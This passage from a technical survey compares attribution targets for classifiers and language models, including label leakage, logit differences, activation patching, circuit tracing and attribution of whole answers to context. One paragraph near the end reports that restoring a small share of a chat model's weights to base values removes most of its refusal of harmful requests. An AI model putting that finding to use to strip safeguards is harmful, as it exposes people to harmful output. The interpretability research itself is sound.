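In practice, the correct label is usually unknown, so they repeated the comparison with explanations for the predicted class. The table gives the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over the number of features shown. Values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the single-class counterparts of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL:

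| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The divergence-based versions did better on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but slightly worse on the discharge summaries. The 95% intervals for SHAP-S and SHAP-KL overlap on the photographs and the summaries, so of these three datasets, only the heart recordings clearly separate the two methods. The difference was large on CIFAR-10, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. The score also favours divergence-based methods in principle because, as Jethani and colleagues prove, the best possible ranking for it minimises the divergence from the full prediction.

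They still recommend single-class attributions for questions about one fixed class, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing. The leak comes more from hiding features than from the attributions themselves. In the example, the full list for class 1 shows that C counts against that class, with −0.332. Showing the main features for and against a class is therefore a simple precaution.

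### Later work on leakage

An explanation that depends only on the input can still give away more than the features it shows. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example with two independent binary features and a label equal to their sum:

| x₁ | x₂ | Feature shown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
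| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Someone who knows this selection rule can always work out the label, a sum of two features, from the one feature shown, because the choice of feature reveals the value of the hidden one. The shown value alone should not be enough to determine the sum. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that, to avoid leakage, the probability of showing a set of features must depend only on the values of those features. SHAP-KL does not generally meet this condition, because its ranking uses the whole input. It has the weaker guarantee that the selected features cannot predict the label better than the whole input does.

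The paper's own method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features step by step. It chooses each new feature using only the values it has already revealed, and it never hides a revealed feature. But SUWR trains a predictor to work with the revealed features, so it builds an interpretable model rather than attributing an existing model's output.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) studies methods that train the feature selector and the predictor together, such as L2X and INVASE. These methods can leak information through the selection when one feature determines which others matter. Suppose a diagnosis depends on a blood test for younger patients and on a scan for older ones. If the selector shows the blood test only for younger patients, the predictor can infer the age group from the selection. The selector can then leave out age, although the diagnosis depends on it.

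Leakage is also hard to detect from the outside. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) examines EVAL-X, a test that should give low scores to explanations that merely encode the predicted label. The researchers chose words by how strongly they were associated with that label, without using anything else about the model. On a set of film reviews, ten such words gave an accuracy of 83.7%, above the threshold for passing. A high score therefore shows that the selected words predict the label, but not that the model relied on them.

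## How are a language model's next-token probabilities attributed?

To explain a single next token, researchers usually attribute the difference between its logit and an alternative token's. This difference doesn't depend on any other token's logit. To explain a whole answer, they usually attribute its log-probability, because log-probabilities add up over the answer's tokens. With this choice, a passage gets little credit if it repeats information the model already has.

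### A classifier with tens of thousands of classes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes that makes a new prediction for every token of its answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, attributing every probability computed for a 100-token answer to each token of a 500-token prompt would produce 2.5 billion values.

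Each predicted word also has to meet several requirements at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The next word has to end in "-ing", suit a dog and be something people want to stop. An ordinary attribution for "barking" mostly highlights the last word, "from", which explains only the "-ing". Explaining why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and explaining why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

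### Four targets for one token

Four quantities are in common use, and each answers a different question:

- The token's logit: what raised this token's score?
- Its log-probability: what made it likely compared with the whole vocabulary?
- The logit difference between two tokens: why this token and not that one?
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two predictions: what changed the prediction at all?

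Suppose a model is completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". It starts with probabilities of 0.01 each for "Mary" and "John", 0.4 for "the" and 0.1 for "them". The table shows what each of five features would do on its own. A feature here can be a word in the prompt or a part of the network.

| Effect of the feature | Logit of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" | KL divergence |
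|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every logit by 3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises both names by 4 | +4 | +3.27 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Raises "Mary" by 2 | +2 | +1.94 | +2 | 0.04 |
| Lowers "John" by 2 | 0 | +0.01 | +2 | 0.01 |
| Swaps the probabilities of "the" and "them" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Attributing the logit gives credit to the first feature, although that feature changes no probability. This credit is the shared amount described in earlier sections, which can be large in language models trained with Adam.

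Attributing the log-probability gives the first feature no credit and the second the most, even though the second does not favour Mary over John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a similar case to argue for the logit difference, which gives zero credit to a part of the network that boosts all names. But that zero is misleading if the question is why the model wrote a name instead of "the", because the second feature multiplies the probability of "Mary" by 26.

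The logit difference also treats the third and fourth features equally, though the fourth barely changes the probability of "Mary". Researchers often want this in a multiple-choice test. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures how much the correct option's logit changes relative to the mean logit of all four options, because part of a network may support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

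Only the KL divergence detects the fifth feature. But it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish evidence for "Mary" from evidence against it, and here it ranks a swap of two irrelevant words far above the feature that raises "Mary".

The logit difference, like any contrast between two outputs, converts easily into a ratio of probabilities. In one experiment in *Distilled Circuits* (2025), disabling a circuit (a group of components responsible for a behaviour) cut the difference from 6.12 to −0.28, so the correct token went from 455 times as likely as the wrong one to 0.76 times as likely.

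### Do contrasts identify the right words?

Yin and Neubig tested contrasts on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. They used 12 sentence patterns, two models (GPT-2 and GPT-Neo) and three attribution methods. They applied each method both to the model's output for the correct word alone and to the difference between its outputs for the correct and wrong words.

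Overall, the contrastive versions agreed better with the known evidence than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. For most methods, this advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This fits the "barking" example, where the ordinary attribution focused on the nearest word. However, the test is well suited to contrastive methods because each pair differs only in the grammatical choice that defines the evidence.

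A second experiment tested whether the explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses in total.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
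| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasing words | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasing words, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the gains in accuracy are statistically significant after accounting for differences between participants and word pairs. But the gains are only about 1.5 percentage points, and when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, participants did no better than chance with any explanation. Because the explanations were for the word GPT-2 had chosen, they could have given away part of the answer, though Yin and Neubig consider this unlikely with heatmaps.

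A user also has to choose which rival tokens to compare, because there are so many. Yin and Neubig computed contrasts with 10,000 rival tokens and grouped the rivals whose explanations were similar. For the word "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "man", one group contained words for lifeless things, such as "fruit" and "ship". Comparing one rival from each group may therefore reveal the main reasons for a prediction.

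### How the target changes which parts of a network look important

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same choice of target. A standard technique, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its internal activations.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Repeat the second run with one component's activation replaced by the stored one, and measure how far the output moves back towards "Paris".

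Zhang and Nanda compared targets for this technique on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, this ratio was 4.33 with the answer's probability as the target and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of target changed which position appeared more important.

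Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. After swapping the names, they detected both heads using either the logit difference or the KL divergence, but only one using the probability.

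Measuring probability missed one head because the corrupted prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03. No head could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. The missed head lowered it by 0.022. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability started at 0.0005, and changes in probability revealed neither head, while changes in the logit difference still revealed both.

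Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probabilities and recommend the logit difference. Their argument does not apply to log-probabilities, which have no lower limit. When a probability falls from 0.03 to 0.003, it drops by only 0.027, but the log-probability drops by 2.3.

### When two tokens are not enough

The logit difference remains the standard choice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes its change between the original and altered prompts as the canonical measure for this kind of analysis. When an answer has several tokens, the paper uses only the first. This fails if two answers start with the same token, because their logit difference is then always zero. "South Korea" and "South Africa" are an example if the tokenizer splits both after "South".

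Other tasks have many correct answers. For example, when the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any number above 41 is correct. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the total probability of the correct numbers minus that of the incorrect ones. By linearity, the attributions for this difference are the sum of those for the correct numbers minus the sum of those for the incorrect ones.

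*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) considers effects on the whole vocabulary. It studies how adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse or accept requests, and checks the logit difference against a "directional" KL divergence. Let P be the original prediction, P* the prediction for the altered input and P′ the prediction after patching. The directional measure is

KL(P* ‖ P′) − KL(P ‖ P′)

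It is higher when the patched prediction is closer to the original one. The two targets gave nearly the same results, and a short calculation helps explain why. Writing out both divergences and collecting the terms that depend on P′ gives

constant + Σ (Pₖ − P*ₖ) log P′ₖ

The weights Pₖ − P*ₖ sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the softmax denominator cancels and the logits o′ₖ can replace the log-probabilities:

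constant + Σ (Pₖ − P*ₖ) o′ₖ

The directional divergence is thus a logit contrast that weights each token's logit by the token's change in probability. If the two original predictions differ only in how they divide probability between two tokens, the divergence is proportional to the ordinary logit difference. Unlike a single KL divergence, it can be negative, and one can compute it from logit attributions because it is linear in the logits.

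### Attribution graphs and the average logit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a next token with an attribution graph. The graph runs from the prompt's tokens, through internal features that people can often interpret, to the logits of likely next tokens. Each edge is a direct linear effect, because the method holds the network's nonlinear steps outside these features fixed. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to internal features that promote each word's first letter.

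Each final node in the graph represents a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, which is the class-centred version from earlier sections. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds graphs of this type, computes this target by subtracting the vocabulary's average output vector from each token's output vector.

Subtracting the average hardly changes an amount that only a few classes share, as in the husky and malamute example, so a feature that raises "Mary" and "John" equally still looks like strong evidence for both. The graph has nodes for the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Because the edges are linear, a reader can find how much a feature favors "Mary" over "John" by subtracting its edge into "John" from its edge into "Mary".

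A reader can do this only for features that remain in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues shrink their graphs by keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the final logits, with each logit weighted by its token's probability. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the influence. The calculation uses the absolute sizes of the edges, so a feature that raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally can rank as high as one that raises some of them more than others.

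Ameisen and colleagues tested this ranking by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction. The influence scores predicted the divergence better than the direct edges to the logits did. Neither the scores nor the divergence has a sign, so the test supports using the scores to choose which features to keep, but not to infer the direction of their effects.

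### Matryoshka attribution

Integrated gradients and activation patching score each component by a fixed formula. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores instead. It attributes the logit difference between the correct tokens for the original prompt and a counterfactual prompt.

At each training step, the method draws a random number k. It keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components at their original values, moves the others towards their values for the counterfactual prompt, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. This produces a single ranking that has to work for circuits of every size. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a centred version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores improve on that version.

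They evaluated the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of a model and a task. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include the John-and-Mary sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. If dₖ is the logit difference with k components kept, the benchmark computes

faithfulness = (dₖ − d₀) / (d_all − d₀)

This measure is 0 if the circuit is empty and 1 if the circuit favors the correct token as strongly as the full model does. The final score is the area under the curve of this measure as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the network. Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the second-place method.

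A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits' logit difference in favor of the correct token is several times the model's, probably because the circuits leave out components that reduce this difference. Arora and colleagues point out that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor results at others.

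They therefore add a measure called compactness, which checks only whether the correct token still beats the counterfactual one and gives more weight to small circuits. Matryoshka attribution scored higher than integrated gradients with the same logit-difference target on the benchmark's own measure for every type of component. On compactness, it was ahead for some types and slightly behind for others. A variant that more often draws small values of k beat integrated gradients on compactness but scored lower on the original measure. Matryoshka attribution is thus clearly better at producing large logit differences, but less consistently better at finding small circuits that preserve the answer.

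### Why log-probabilities add up over an answer

A model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

By linearity, a feature's attribution for the whole answer is then the sum of its attributions for the individual tokens. This requires keeping the original answer fixed and recomputing its probability for each altered prompt.

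Suppose a passage in the prompt raises the probability of an answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of its second from 0.2 to 0.8. The answer's probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.72, a factor of 7.2. The tokens' log-probabilities rise by 0.588 and 1.386, which add up to 1.974, the logarithm of 7.2. The rises in the tokens' probabilities add up to 1.0, but the answer's probability rises by only 0.62. Long answers also have extremely small probabilities. If each of an answer's 500 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵¹, which a program using single-precision numbers would round to zero.

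A contrast between two whole answers should use the difference in their log-probabilities, log P(first answer) − log P(second answer), rather than a difference in logits. For two candidates for the same next token, the two differences are equal because the candidates share a softmax denominator, which cancels. Once two answers have diverged, their later tokens follow different text and have different denominators, which don't cancel.

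### Methods for whole answers

*ContextCite* (2024) attributes an answer to parts of the text supplied with the question, such as sentences or documents. It removes random subsets of these parts, records the probability P of the original answer each time, and fits a sparse linear model, which uses only a few of the parts. The method is similar to LIME, but it fits the log-odds, log [P / (1 − P)], because this scale had worked well with sparse linear models in earlier research on training data. For a long answer, P is so small that the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability, so the choice matters mainly for short answers that the model is nearly sure of.

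Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio:

log [P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token unknown)]

The denominator is the average of the answer's probability over every token that could fill the gap, with each token weighted by the model's probability for that token given the rest of the prompt. This avoids unnatural prompts with missing words. However, a token that the rest of the prompt makes obvious gets a score of almost zero, even if the answer depends on it, because the original token then has almost all the weight in the average.

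A model can also indicate its sources as it writes. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) gives each document an identifier token. For each token the model generates, the method scores the documents using the logits of their identifier tokens. It then combines the scores across each statement into one attribution.

Attribution can also explain a type of behaviour rather than the wording of one answer. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference between a chat model and its base version to groups of weights. To study the chat model's refusal of harmful requests, they score sampled answers with a judge model and weight each answer's log-probability by its score. They also divide the log-probability by the answer's length so that long answers don't dominate the total. Restoring the highest-ranked 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights to their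 base values raised its score for complying with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered its score on a mathematics test only from 81.0 to 79.5. With the same target, expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, gave scores of 59.5 for compliance and 76.5 for mathematics.

### Passages that support an answer without making it likelier

A passage can contain the correct answer and still get an attribution near zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of software documentation confirming that a command works in a certain version. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage hardly changes the probability of the answer.

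To study the problem, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on known documents and compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after. With Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The scores also could not reliably show whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues add that common tests of attributions cannot reveal the problem, because these tests also remove passages and measure the change in the answer's probability.

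Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure, but that depends on what the attributions are for. If the model no longer needs a passage, a low attribution correctly describes the passage's effect on the log-probability, but it misleads a user who wants a list of the passages that support the answer.

The log-probability of an answer can also depend more on wording than on content. Suppose a model answers "The capital is Canberra". An instruction to use full sentences raises the joint probability of the first three words from 0.01 to 0.9, and a passage about Australia raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.95. The instruction gets an attribution of 4.5 and the passage only 1.15, although the passage matters more for getting the answer right. Attributing only the log-probability of "Canberra" avoids this problem.

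### Answers that build on earlier steps

When a model reasons step by step, its final answer may depend on the prompt mainly through text the model has already written. Keeping that text fixed then hides the prompt's influence. For example, if the model has written "She has 12 apples left", deleting the prompt sentence that gave the original number may barely affect the final answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this by attributing each generated token to the prompt and the earlier generated tokens, then following the influence back through all the steps. For example, the final answer might get 80% of its influence from an intermediate result and 20% from the question, while the intermediate result gets 90% from a sentence in the prompt and 10% from the question. The question then receives 28% of the credit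 and the sentence receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, whereas the direct method would give the sentence none.

To produce these percentages, the method, called CAGE, sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one for each token. The results are therefore shares, not changes in log-probability. They cannot show that a sentence lowered the answer's probability, and they give a token that barely depended on the prompt the same weight as one that depended on it heavily.

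Their experiments also compare two targets directly. Both versions replace a sentence of the prompt with end-of-text tokens, but one measures the drop in log-probability of the generated tokens and the other the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The test questions were mathematical word problems with irrelevant sentences added. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit (higher is better). The deletion score tracks the answer's probability as the highest-ranked sentences disappear (lower is better). These are averages over four Llama and Qwen models:

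| Target | Coverage, direct influence only | Coverage, with CAGE | Deletion score, direct influence only | Deletion score, with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-probability | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.252 | 0.193 |
| KL divergence | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.214 | 0.197 |

With direct influence only, the KL divergence did better on both measures, even though the deletion score is based on the answer's probability. The KL divergence may detect early sentences that change the probabilities of alternative tokens without changing the chosen token. With CAGE, the KL divergence still had slightly better coverage, and the deletion scores were almost equal. On these problems, including the intermediate steps improved the log-probability version more than switching to the KL divergence did.
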